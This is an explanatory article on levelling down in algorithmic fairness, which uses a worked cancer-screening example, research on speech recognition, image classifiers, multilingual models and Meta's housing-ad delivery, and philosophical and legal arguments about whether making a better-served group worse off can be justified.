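# Levelling down and trade-offs in fixing performance disparities

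## What is levelling down, and why does closing a performance gap cause it?

In fair machine learning, levelling down means making an AI system worse for one group of people to equalise performance across groups, without benefiting anyone else. The term comes from political philosophy. When a system works better for one group than for another, a developer can close the gap by improving results for the worse-performing group or by worsening them for the better-performing one. If success is measured only by the difference between the groups, both methods score equally well.

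Speech recognition provides an example of such a gap. The usual measure of its accuracy is the word error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing or added words per hundred words spoken. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial systems averaged an error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, as *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) recounts, and the difference remained when the speakers used identical phrases. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 prominent recognisers from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of recordings, and compared a standard accent in each set with the accent that the systems handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points (Irish English against standard southern British) to 26 (Vietnamese English against mainstream US English). It shrank reliably over the period in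 only two of the eight sets.

Speakers of mainstream US English are the better-served group here, and speakers of Vietnamese English are the worse-served group. These labels describe results on one measure, not a group's wider position in society. The performance gap is the difference between the two groups' results. The sensible way to close it is levelling up, which means improving the service for the worse-served group. Nobody would choose to garble mainstream speakers' transcripts instead. There is room for levelling up, since Metzger and colleagues found that only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own technical reports on these systems took any account of accent. But when a system makes yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether they get a loan or a follow-up scan, standard fairness software can make results worse for the better-served group without anyone having asked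 for it.

### The rates that fairness measures compare

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives a positive decision. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of a group's true cases that receive a positive decision, such as the share of group members with the disease whom the program flags. With Y = 1 for a true case, Ŷ = 1 for a positive decision and S for the group, the selection rate of group s is P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s) and its recall is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = s).

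Recall is the natural rate to watch in medicine, where a missed case means delayed treatment. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared how often CheXzero, a chest X-ray model, missed each of 48 findings in women and in men, using a large Spanish collection of X-rays. The two miss rates differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of the findings, and by 24 points for one of them, multiple nodules.

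A parity measure is a fairness measure that a system satisfies when a chosen rate is equal across groups. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, equal opportunity requires equal recall, and predictive equality requires equal false positive rates (the share of people without the condition whom the system flags). Exact equality requires large trade-offs and is rarely achievable with finite data, so developers normally accept any gap below a set tolerance.

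### The 2023 critique

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023, later published in the Michigan Technology Law Review, 2024), Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute criticised the field for levelling down. They argued that common methods for enforcing parity needlessly make better-served groups worse off, and proposed minimum levels of performance for every group instead.

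They count a loss to the better-served group as levelling down only if it is not needed to help the other group. If a clinic moves a nurse from one ward to another, the first ward's loss makes the second ward's gain possible, so this is redistribution. If the clinic sends the nurse home instead, the wards may end up equal, but this is levelling down because neither ward gains.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Unfair Fairness*, a website by members of the same team, gives an example about bail. An algorithm wrongly rates many low-risk Black defendants as likely to reoffend. Its developers can shrink the gap with white defendants by changing the algorithm's least certain "high risk" ratings of Black defendants to "low risk". But each further change is more likely to be a mistake, and at some point the developers decide that the risk is too high to continue. If a gap remains, the only way left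 to close it is to change some white defendants' ratings from "low risk" to "high risk". This keeps some people in jail who would have awaited trial at home, without helping any Black defendant.

Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) use the term more loosely in *Fairness May Backfire*, applying it to any case in which fairness comes from making one or both groups worse off. The nurse's transfer would also count under their definition.

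### A screening example

This example shows why a method might close a performance gap by making one group worse off, with no benefit to anyone, instead of helping the other group. A hospital uses a program that estimates each patient's risk of cancer and flags some patients for follow-up. In group A, 80 people have a 75% risk, 50 have a 60% risk and 100 have a 10% risk. In group B, 80 people have a 75% risk, 75 have a 40% risk and 100 have a 10% risk. Each group has 100 expected cases of cancer.

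The most accurate rule is to flag everyone whose risk exceeds 50%. In group A, this rule flags the 75% and 60% bands and finds 90 of the 100 cases. In group B, it flags only the 75% band and finds 60 of 100. Recall is therefore 90% in group A and 60% in group B, even though the program applies the same threshold to everyone and its risk estimates are correct for both groups. The gap arises because more of group B's cases fall below the threshold.

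If the hospital now requires equal recall, it can stop flagging the 60% band in group A, which lowers A's recall to 60%, or start flagging the 40% band in group B, which raises B's recall to 90%.

| Rule | Recall, A | Recall, B | Missed cases | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone above 50% | 90% | 60% | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Equal recall at 60% | 60% | 60% | 80 | 40 | 120 |
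| Equal recall at 90% | 90% | 90% | 20 | 105 | 125 |

Levelling down adds 10 errors and levelling up adds 15, so a method that maximizes accuracy under equal recall will set recall at 60% for both groups. This closes the performance gap, but it leaves 30 more people in group A with an undetected cancer and does not change the results for group B.

### Why the search for accuracy ends there

Equal recall removes the difference between two groups' rates but does not set their level, so 60% and 60% satisfies it as well as 90% and 90%. Developers usually choose the level that maximizes accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. They start from the most accurate rule, which has a gap in recall, and change some decisions to close it. Every change lowers accuracy, so they choose the changes that close the most gap per added error, which may be in either group. This search does not distinguish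 between helping the worse-served group and hurting the better-served one. Mittelstadt and colleagues credit Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) with the proof that changing decisions in this way gives the most accurate result that parity allows. The outcome is therefore a correct solution to the problem the developers set, not a software bug.

In the screening example, leaving a person at 60% risk unflagged raises the chance of an error from 40% to 60%, which adds 0.2 expected errors. Flagging a person at 40% risk adds the same 0.2. But the person at 60% risk is more likely to have cancer, so lowering group A's recall takes only 50 changed decisions, while raising group B's by the same amount takes 75. Lowering A's recall by one point therefore adds a third of an error, while raising B's by one point adds half an error. More generally, when two groups have equal numbers of cases and the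 threshold is 50%, unflagging people just above the threshold adds fewer errors per point of recall than flagging people the same distance below it.

Group size can reverse this. If group B were a fifth as large, with the same mix of risks, raising its recall to 90% would add only 3 errors, while lowering A's would still add 10. The most accurate solution would then be to level up. This matters because the worse-served group is often a small minority.

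How errors are weighted matters even more. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, which few doctors would accept. If the hospital counted a missed cancer as 1.1 false alarms, equal recall at 90% would already be the solution with the lower weighted error. If it counted a missed cancer as two false alarms, the original program would flag group B's 40% band without any fairness requirement, and there would be no gap to close. Much of the harm in the example comes from combining parity with an objective that gives too little weight to finding the disease.

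### Most real solutions mix the two moves

The example is deliberately extreme, since group B gains nothing. In practice, the most accurate solution usually combines a fall in one group with a rise in the other. This happens with the same 485 patients if the hospital requires equal selection rates instead of equal recall. The program at first flags 57% of group A and 31% of group B. The most accurate way to equalise these rates is to stop flagging anyone in A's 60% band and flag about nine more people from B's 40% band, which brings both groups to 35%. Cutting A's rate further would mean dropping people at 75% risk, whose predictions are much more certain, so adding people from B causes fewer errors.

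Yang and colleagues proved that the pattern holds generally. They studied the best rule possible with unlimited data, and their result covers all three parity measures above for practically any distribution of risks. If the system may use group membership, the most accurate fair rule raises the threshold for the better-served group and lowers it for the worse-served group, so the first group's rate cannot rise and the second's cannot fall. A tighter tolerance pushes both further in the same directions. For equal recall in the screening example, thresholds of 62% for group A and about 42% for group B fit their formula. Group A's 60% band falls below its new threshold. Nobody in group B has a risk between 42% and 50%, so B gains nothing. In a real population, where risks are spread out smoothly, some people would fall in that range and B's recall would rise a little.

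The second part of the proof concerns precision, the share of flagged people who are cases. Precision moves in the opposite direction to the selection rate, so it rises for the better-served group and falls for the worse-served group. In the example, levelling up lowers group B's precision from 75% to 58%, because 45 of the 75 newly flagged people are healthy. That may be acceptable for a follow-up scan, but it is more troubling in lending, where people who receive loans they cannot repay end up with damaged credit.

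The guaranteed gain for the worse-served group only partly answers the 2023 critique. The theorem shows that this group does not lose, but not that the better-served group had to lose. When the system can set a separate threshold for each group and nothing limits the number of people it flags, the hospital could lower B's threshold and leave A's alone. In the equal-selection solution, adding the nine extra patients from group B did not require dropping the fifty from group A.

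### When the system cannot use group membership

In many settings, the law rules out separate thresholds. For example, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lending decisions that depend explicitly on race or gender. A developer can still enforce parity by adjusting the threshold according to other features that are more common in one group, but then the guarantee no longer holds. Yang and colleagues show that both groups can rise or fall together in this case.

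Suppose the screening program's only information about a patient is the referring clinic, and one clinic's borderline patients come mostly from group A. Raising the threshold for that clinic lowers A's recall a lot. It also excludes the few borderline patients from group B, so B's recall falls slightly. The gap narrows, but both groups are worse off. Lowering the threshold at a clinic with mostly group B patients would instead raise B's recall a lot and A's slightly. Yang and colleagues call people whose features resemble those of the other group "masked candidates". Because of these people, a change aimed at one group also affects the other.

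If the flipped decisions are all removals among people who resemble the better-served group, or all additions among people who resemble the worse-served group, both rates must move in the same direction. If both kinds of flip occur, the result depends on the data, and a group that loses under a loose tolerance can even gain under a tighter one. A developer in this position cannot predict from the choice of parity measure alone who will be worse off.

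### What the toolkits did, and what a gap cannot reveal

Mittelstadt and colleagues also tried two widely used toolkits: Fairlearn, an open-source package that began at Microsoft, and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both runs, one group's results rose and the other's fell. The Fairlearn run used the Adult dataset, US census records from which models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For that run, they raised the depth of the decision trees, meaning the maximum number of successive tests applied to each person's data, from 4 to 10. It is unclear which population the AI Fairness 360 result describes, because the 2023 version of the paper names one dataset in the text and another in the figure caption.

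That is the mixed pattern, and on the narrow definition it does not settle whether levelling down took place. The paper acknowledges that a reported gap cannot show whether the fall was needed. In the screening example, suppose that the hospital has exactly 210 follow-up scans, the number the original program used, and fills every slot. To reach equal recall, it must move 30 scans from group A's 60% band to group B's 40% band, which brings both groups to 72%. The hospital finds 18 fewer cancers in group A and 12 more in group B, and B's gain could not have happened without A's loss. Now suppose that scans are plentiful and the hospital's software produces the same 72% for both groups. The hospital would publish identical figures, with the same gap of zero and the same rates before and after, but missing 18 more cancers in group A would have done nothing to help group B.

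To tell the cases apart, a developer would have to restore group A's old decisions and check whether group B's recall could stay at 72%. Mittelstadt and colleagues found that fair machine learning researchers do not do the measurement, reporting and analysis that would justify such a loss.

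## Must a fairer system be less accurate, or worse for someone?

A fairer system need not be less accurate or worse for anyone. Many systems fall short of the best that their data, models and budgets allow. A developer can improve such a system for the worse-served group without hurting anyone, and can sometimes raise overall accuracy too. Making the system fairer has to lower accuracy or leave someone worse off only once those improvements have run out.

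People use "trade-off" here to mean either a trade between overall accuracy and the size of the performance gap, or a trade between one group's performance and another's. Either can occur without the other. In the screening example, raising group B's recall to 90% adds 15 errors, which lowers overall accuracy, but neither group's recall falls. If a system is instead 90% accurate for one group and 80% accurate for another of equal size, a new version that is 85% accurate for both closes the gap and keeps overall accuracy at 85%, but the first group's accuracy falls.

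Who loses also depends on the measure. The same change raises group B's errors from 60 to 75, because most of the newly flagged people are healthy, so B's recall improves even though its accuracy falls.

### Forced trades and avoidable losses

A model is on the Pareto frontier if no available model serves one group better without serving another worse. Switching between two models on the frontier therefore forces a trade-off between groups. A model off the frontier involves an avoidable loss, because some available model would serve at least one group better and no group worse.

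When the hospital has exactly 210 follow-up scans, the original program and equal recall at 72% are both on the frontier, because each uses every scan and one group can gain only if the other gives up scans. Equal recall at 60% is not on the frontier, because it uses only 160 of the scans. It closes the gap between the groups just as equal recall at 72% does, but is worse for both.

Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, worked out a designer's best available choices in general, using average error to measure how well an algorithm serves each group. If the algorithm can use group membership, and nothing limits the number of positive decisions, the designer can set each group's error independently. One algorithm then gives both groups their lowest possible error, so there is no trade-off between groups. If a gap remains, the designer can shrink it only by levelling down, which means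 raising the better-served group's error without helping the other group.

If the algorithm cannot use group membership, the answer depends on its inputs. Liang and colleagues call the inputs "group-balanced" if each group does better than the other under the algorithm that suits it best. In that case, fairness can never justify a change that raises both groups' errors, because there is a less harmful way to narrow the gap. The inputs are "group-skewed" if one group does better even under the algorithm that suits the other group best. This can happen when a hospital keeps more accurate records for rich patients than for poor ones. With group-skewed inputs, narrowing the gap beyond a certain point raises both groups' errors. Liang and colleagues treat whether that is ever worth doing as a moral question and take no position on it.

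These results assume that the designer knows the whole population. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, studied a designer who has to estimate one linear model for two groups from a limited sample. The estimated model falls short of the one the designer was aiming for, and the shortfall can be very uneven, with one group's error rising while the other's falls. Their bound on the shortfall shrinks with the square root of the sample sizes, so halving the bound takes about four times as much data.

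### The argument that a trade-off is inevitable

Discussions of fairness often assume that a fairer system must be less accurate. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States about automated decisions. Some had to choose between hiring systems, none of which was both fair and correct. The options ranged from one that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that favoured nobody but was highly incorrect.

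The argument that a fairer system must be less accurate starts with the fact that no real model is perfect, and the most accurate one usually makes more errors for some groups than for others. Requiring equal performance across groups then rules that model out, and none of the remaining models can be more accurate. Smith, Harvey and colleagues explain in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) that a trade-off between groups depends on the further premise that the developer cannot improve accuracy for the worst-served group. If that is true, the only way to close the gap is to reduce accuracy for the better-served groups.

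This logic is sound if the data and the class of models are fixed and the labels (the recorded outcomes the model learns from) are correct. In practice, a developer can often change all three.

Better data can make a system both fairer and more accurate. Smith and colleagues tested this on US property taxes, which local governments charge in proportion to an official estimate of each home's value. The officials often know little more about a home than its size and age, so their estimates tend towards the local average. These estimates are too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones, so the owners of cheap homes pay more than their share. Fairness here means a less regressive tax, not a smaller gap between two groups.

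For each of 2,059 counties, Smith and colleagues built one model from three facts about each home and another that added up to 12 more, depending on what was available. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. A model based on three facts is easy to improve on, so they also added census data about neighbourhoods to the official estimates already in use. This made a significant difference in only 238 of 1,619 counties, but both accuracy and fairness improved in 229 of those 238.

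The two improve together because extra information moves the estimates away from the average. This is not guaranteed, however. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed against their estimates at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal corrects a real error, but usually by cutting the tax on an expensive home, so appeals can make the estimates more accurate and the tax more regressive. Smith and colleagues also caution that an office whose estimates are already close to the best possible may have less room to improve both.

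A larger model can also remove a trade-off. Researchers have long worried about a "curse of multilinguality", in which each new language makes a language model worse at the languages it already handles. Improving other languages would then make the model worse for English speakers, who are usually the better-served group. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns, and kept the amount of English text constant. The average score on English tests was 50.1% with 25 other languages and 49.6% with 400, a difference well within the margin of error. When they gave rare languages a larger share of the remaining text, English scores were lower throughout and fell from 43.2% to 42.1% as languages were added. They attribute such losses to limited model capacity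 and noisy data in rare languages, not to the number of languages.

Holding English text constant protects English, though, and a developer with a fixed budget may not be able to do that. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, divided the training text evenly, so that each new language reduced the share of the others. They found a mild cost, which they expressed as

L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β

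L is the model's prediction error in one language, K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text in that language. L∞ is the error that no amount of scaling removes, and the other letters are constants. The estimated value of φ is 0.11, so a model that covers more languages needs to be somewhat larger. The estimated value of ψ is −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own as more are added, because training on one language improves prediction in others.

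To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any existing one, a model would need to be 1.4 times as large and train on 2.74 times as much text in total, which takes about 3.8 times as much computing power. The loss of efficiency was greatest for English, which gains less from other languages than they gain from it. Developers therefore face a trade-off between languages when model size and budget are fixed, but those who can afford to scale up can avoid it.

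In *English is Not All You Need* (2026), adding languages to the later stages of training generally improved results or left them stable. Results clearly declined only for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and on only one of the two tasks. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that capacity needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to preserve the quality of a model's internal representations of text. It also reports a loss of quality in practice, so existing models do not reach this theoretical limit.

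Labels can be wrong too. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a US healthcare algorithm that was meant to find patients with high needs but used their healthcare costs as a stand-in. It favoured white patients, and fewer Black patients received the support they needed. A fairer version could look less accurate when judged by cost but more accurate when judged by need, in which case the apparent trade-off comes from the choice of label.

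Some gaps may remain. In *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) point out that a diagnosis can be harder to make in one group than in another, and that standard fairness methods may not help when the difference is large. Equal results can also hide a weakness in the system, because groups with poor access to healthcare tend to have more advanced disease by the time they are scanned, and advanced disease is easier to detect.

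### Methods that made every group worse off

The argument for an inevitable trade-off also assumes that fairness methods find the best model that satisfies their requirement. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) showed that this assumption can be badly wrong. It tested existing fairness methods on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise attributes such as eyeglasses. The methods narrowed the accuracy gap between people labelled male and everyone else, but they did so by lowering accuracy for both groups, and more for the better-served one. Chris Russell co-wrote both this paper and the 2023 critique.

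They start from the fact that large image classifiers fit their training data almost perfectly. There is therefore almost no gap between groups on the training images, and a method that enforces equality there has nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new images, because the classifier generalises less well for one group than for the other. Methods that ignore this can still narrow the gap by making the classifier worse, for example by adding noise to its training. Ferrante and Echeveste describe the crudest way to do this, which is to replace more and more of the predictions with random guesses until the gap disappears and the system is useless.

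If poor generalisation is the problem, more varied training data should help. Zietlow and colleagues used an image generator to blend similar photographs into new ones that shared the same attribute. With 10,000 original training images, this raised accuracy from 85.68% to 85.91% for the worse-served group, and slightly overall. The gap in recall widened from 23.18 to 24.65 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at that gap would have rejected the change. The accuracy gain was small, however, and in a separate comparison the same approach lowered recall.

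They then split each gender by whether the person had the attribute, making four groups. This time they used 160,000 images and kept generating new ones for whichever group was doing worst. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 61.74% to 68.06%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.37% to 85.77%. Adding images without targeting a group barely changed either figure.

Some conflict is built into these four groups. Accuracy among people who wear glasses is the share the classifier labels as wearing them, while accuracy among people without glasses is the share it labels as not wearing them. Lowering the threshold for the "glasses" label therefore helps people who wear them and hurts people who don't. Better images could improve accuracy for both, but changing the threshold alone cannot.

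Not all fairness methods make everyone worse off, and some apparent harm is due to chance. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested four methods on prediction tasks that use US census survey data. When a method had narrowed a gap by race or by sex, Tomar checked groups defined by both, such as Black women. In 69.9% of these cases, the gap between the combined groups had grown or accuracy for the worst-served one had fallen.

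Retraining the ordinary model with a different random seed produced the same pattern 55.0% of the time. When one of the four methods is excluded, the rate for the other three is 46.9%, below this chance level. These rates do not count cases in which every group lost. They show only that a narrower gap by race or sex often coincides with a worse result for some combined group, and that this often happens by chance.

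The exception was a method that sets a separate threshold for each group to achieve equalised odds, meaning equal recall and equal false positive rates. It lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-served combined group. Part of that drop arose because the method aims for balanced accuracy, which gives true cases and non-cases equal weight. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst-served group. Tomar concludes that this is levelling down.

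The screening example shows why equalised odds is so demanding. If only recall must be equal, the hospital can lower group B's threshold and accept more false alarms there. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, so the hospital can do this only if group A's false alarms increase too. The system can then perform no better for any group than it can for the group whose cases are hardest to tell apart from non-cases. The loss to the better-served group is unavoidable, but only because the developer chose this requirement.

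### Evening out who sees housing ads

Avoidable losses also occur in systems already in use. In 2022, Meta settled with the US Department of Justice over alleged discrimination in how it delivered housing ads. It agreed to adjust delivery so that each gender and racial group's share of an ad's impressions (times it is shown) roughly matched that group's share of the eligible audience. Meta's system does this by raising or lowering the advertiser's bids for particular users.

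The settlement did not require the total audience to stay the same size. Simulations by Joachim Baumann and colleagues in 2024 had suggested that evening out ad delivery can level down access unless the rules prevent total impressions from falling. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested whether this happened with real ads. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads with the same budget, and declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. None of the ads was about housing, because Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads and the other ad in each pair had to stay undeclared.

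The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 pairs that tested for race, it reduced the mismatch between the people who saw the ad and the eligible audience from above 10% to below 10%. But across all 36 pairs, the average number of people who saw an ad fell by 9.82%, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. For a hair product ad that Meta's system would normally show mostly to Black women, Imana and colleagues compared the number of people reached in each group, three times by race and three times by gender. In four of the six comparisons, fewer people in both groups saw the ad. The paired ads went to separate audiences, so competition from other advertisers may explain some of the differences, but the average pattern is clear.

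Counting impressions can also produce odd results. Imana and colleagues note that an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced by gender.

To see whether the loss was avoidable, they tried a simpler method, dividing each ad's budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men and running a separate campaign for each. In another 36 comparisons with Meta's system, this reached more Black people, more white people, more women and more men in the vast majority of cases, for the same money. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal exposure, and advertisers may not know the race or gender of their audience. But Meta already estimates race for its own system, so it could split budgets for them.

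## Can it be right to make a better-served group worse off?

According to almost every moral theory, it is wrong to make one group worse off when nobody else gains. Philosophers disagree about whether the resulting equality has any value to weigh against the loss, and about a few special cases in which the loss might be worth imposing. Developers who set fairness software to maximise accuracy under exact parity have in effect taken an extreme position, because they put equality first and use accuracy only to choose among equal options. In the screening example, this means 30 more missed cancers to bring the gap to zero, and the software would select an option with any larger number if every other equal option were less accurate.

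### Parfit's objection

In *Equality or Priority?*, a lecture from 1991, the British philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two kinds of egalitarian. Telic egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, so greater equality makes an outcome better. Deontic egalitarians think equality matters because of how people ought to treat one another. On their view, an inequality that nobody caused need not be bad.

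Parfit's levelling-down objection applies to the telic view. Suppose some people are blind, and a disaster then blinds everyone else. Nobody gains, but the inequality is gone, so a telic egalitarian has to call the disaster an improvement in one respect. Parfit's objection is that it seems absurd to find anything good in the disaster, even for an egalitarian who thinks it bad overall.

The argument needs a further premise, that one outcome cannot be better than another in any respect unless it is better for someone. In *Egalitarianism Defended* (2003), the philosopher Larry Temkin challenged a broad form of this premise, the wide person-affecting principle. In Temkin's best-known counterexample, cruel people live happier lives than kind people. Making the cruel less happy would help nobody, but many people think the outcome would be more just because the cruel don't deserve to be happier.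 Anyone who agrees has accepted that an outcome can be better in one respect without being better for anyone. This weakens the premise, but it does not show that equality is a value of this kind, since someone can believe in desert and still see nothing good in everyone being blind.

Most egalitarians are pluralists, for whom equality is one value among several. A pluralist can say that making everyone blind would be better for equality but far worse for welfare, and terrible overall. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) note in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that Temkin and G. A. Cohen defend equality as the best description of justice even when it requires levelling down, though only before justice is balanced against other values. *The ideal of equal health revisited* defends a more cautious pluralism, in which levelling down is never good but equality often is.

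A simple formula shows how little the dispute changes in practice. Let x be the welfare of the better-off group and y that of an equally large worse-off group, and let w be the weight that a pluralist gives to the gap. The value of the outcome is then

V = x + y − w(x − y) = (1 − w)x + (1 + w)y

Lowering x while y stays the same improves the outcome only if w is greater than 1, meaning the pluralist cares more about closing the gap than about the welfare lost in closing it. If w is smaller, the pluralist rejects levelling down, as Parfit does, and gives extra weight to gains for the worse-off group.

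Another reply is that inequality is bad because of what it does to people. In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, O'Neill argues that the most plausible egalitarianism is neither straightforwardly telic nor deontic, and starts from the ways inequality can be bad, such as by creating stigma or letting some people dominate others. This is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls relational equality, as opposed to equal shares of some good. If levelling down removes a stigma, it benefits someone, so the objection no longer applies. Whether a performance gap causes such harm depends on the facts. For example, a gap in recall can lead to deaths from missed cancers without humiliating the patients, if they never hear about it.

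### Priority and sufficiency

Some views avoid the objection by rejecting the idea that equality is valuable in itself. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021), by Matthias Kuppler and colleagues, compares two outcomes, (1, 10) and (1, 1). The numbers can stand for how well two groups fare. Strict egalitarianism, on which equality is all that matters, favors (1, 1). On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and only each group's own level counts, not the gap between them. This view favors (1, 10), because moving to (1, 1) would lower one group's level by 9 without raising the other's.

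On the sufficiency view, what matters is whether everyone has enough. If enough means 5, then (1, 10) is better, because one group has enough, whereas neither does in the other outcome. But if enough means 1, both groups have enough in both outcomes, and the view gives no reason to prefer either. A hospital that considered 60% recall sufficient could therefore cut group A from 90% to 60% without violating sufficiency. Ruling that out would require a second principle, such as avoiding waste.

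The two views can also conflict over redistribution. Suppose a change from (1, 10) to (4, 6), so that the worse-off group gains 3 and the other loses 4. On the priority view, this is an improvement if a unit at the bottom counts more than 4/3 as much as a unit at the top. On the sufficiency view with a threshold of 5, one group is below the line both before and after, so the change is an improvement only if how far people fall short also counts.

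When goods are scarce, sufficiency can require inequality. Hertweck and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Ten people each need five units of food to survive, but there are only forty units. If the food were divided equally, each person would get four units and everyone would die, whereas giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

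Giving priority to the worse off is harder to justify when everyone is well off. Roger Crisp, to whom Temkin was replying, imagines a choice in Beverly Hills between giving fine wine to the rich and giving it to the super-rich. If the rich have no stronger claim to the wine, priority for the worse off must stop above some level of well-being. The same doubt arises when a system works 98% of the time for one group and 99% for another, since the first group may not have a stronger claim to improvement.

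### The legal cases

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that fair machine learning has adopted strict egalitarianism by default, and they compare this with two US Supreme Court cases.

After a court ruled against its segregated public facilities in the 1960s, Jackson, Mississippi, opened its parks and zoo to everyone but closed its public swimming pools. The Supreme Court allowed the closure by five votes to four in Palmer v. Thompson (1971), because it applied to Black and white residents alike.

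Heckler v. Mathews (1984) concerned a social security rule that temporarily gave some retired women higher spousal benefits than comparable men. Congress had provided that if a court struck the rule down, the women would lose their advantage and the men would gain nothing. Robert Mathews, a retired postal worker, therefore could not win any money. The Court still let him sue, because it regarded unequal treatment as an injury in itself, which a court could cure either by taking the benefit from the favoured group or by giving it to the other. It then upheld the rule.

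Both decisions rely on formal equality, which requires the same rule for everyone. Substantive equality concerns people's actual circumstances and opportunities, and requires improving them for those who have less. Closing the pools satisfied formal equality without giving any Black resident a place to swim. Mittelstadt and colleagues want fair machine learning to aim for substantive equality.

### Four further harms

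Mittelstadt and colleagues name four harms that levelling down can cause besides the direct loss to the better-served group: stigma, loss of solidarity, unequal concern and missed opportunities for substantive equality. Some of these are more convincing than others when the decision is a software setting.

Jackson's decision to close its pools rather than integrate them was plainly stigmatising. A new threshold in a hospital's software doesn't stigmatise people in this way unless they hear about it, and its developers probably meant no contempt. Leaving a widely known gap unfixed can also be stigmatising.

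Solidarity may suffer if members of the better-served group blame the other group for their loss. But a shared loss could also give both groups a reason to demand a better system.

The charge of unequal concern is strongest when developers could reasonably have helped the worse-served group. In the screening example, choosing equal recall at 60% over equal recall at 90% avoids 65 false alarms but leaves 60 more cancers undetected. A hospital that accepts that trade-off shows little concern for its patients. If the hospital had no way to help group B, the charge would fail, although the loss to group A would still count against levelling down.

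The missed opportunity is that developers may stop looking for better data once the measured gap is zero. This prediction is plausible, but Mittelstadt and colleagues argue for it without measuring how developers behave. In medicine, the missed diagnoses themselves are a stronger reason against levelling down than any of these four harms.

### When a loss might be justified

Mittelstadt and colleagues allow two exceptions. The first is removing an entrenched advantage when goods are scarce. Thomsen's *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* describes a university that ranks hundreds of applicants by predicted performance and admits the top 100. If the ranking overrates applicants from one group, correcting it means that some of them lose their places to other applicants. This redistributes places rather than levelling down, unless the university leaves them empty.

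*From fair predictions to just decisions?* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2022) builds this limit into its rule for equalising outcomes. An institution must hand out everything it has, even if holding some back would make outcomes more equal. In the paper's example, an institution has two units of a good for three candidates, who would benefit by two, three and four points. The rule gives the units to the first and third candidates, which produces the most equal result. Giving them to the second and third would do more good in total but leave a much wider spread.

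The second exception is a temporary withdrawal that puts pressure on someone to fix the inequality. In March 2004, when Oregon's counties disagreed about whether they could marry same-sex couples, Benton County stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled the question. This made opposite-sex couples worse off without immediately helping same-sex couples, but the county did not intend the halt to be permanent. Such pressure can fail, as it did that November when Oregon's voters banned same-sex marriage in the state constitution.

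Withholding a product until it works for everyone can be a case of this second kind. A company that delays a speech recogniser until it can transcribe Vietnamese-accented English loses revenue during the delay, so it has a strong incentive to fix the problem. Unlike Benton County, it can also make the repair itself. But the justification holds only if a repair is feasible and the delay does little damage. Delaying a speech recogniser does little damage because people can type instead. If the hospital withheld its cancer program, patients in group B would also lose a tool that finds 60% of their cancers, so the delay would hurt the people it was meant to help. The withdrawal may also become permanent if a diagnosis is inherently harder in one group.

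Sometimes a product makes so many errors for the worse-served group that its members would be better off without it. Withholding the product then protects them, and the better-served group's loss is not levelling down unless the company could have released the product to that group alone.

### Parity as a duty

Defenders of parity can avoid Parfit's objection by taking the deontic view that an organisation owes each group equal treatment. They then don't have to claim that levelling down makes the outcome better in any way. The philosopher Sune Holm developed one version of this defence from John Broome's theory of fairness, according to which people with equal claims to a good should have equal chances of getting it.

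Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that Broome's principle concerns the chances of actual individuals, whereas parity measures compare groups. The screening example supports them. After the hospital levels down, recall is 60% in both groups, but individual patients still have unequal chances. A cancer patient in the 75% risk band is certain to get a follow-up, while one in group A's 60% band is certain not to. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, makes a similar point about discrimination law, which is based on group averages and not on how benefits and harms are distributed within each group.

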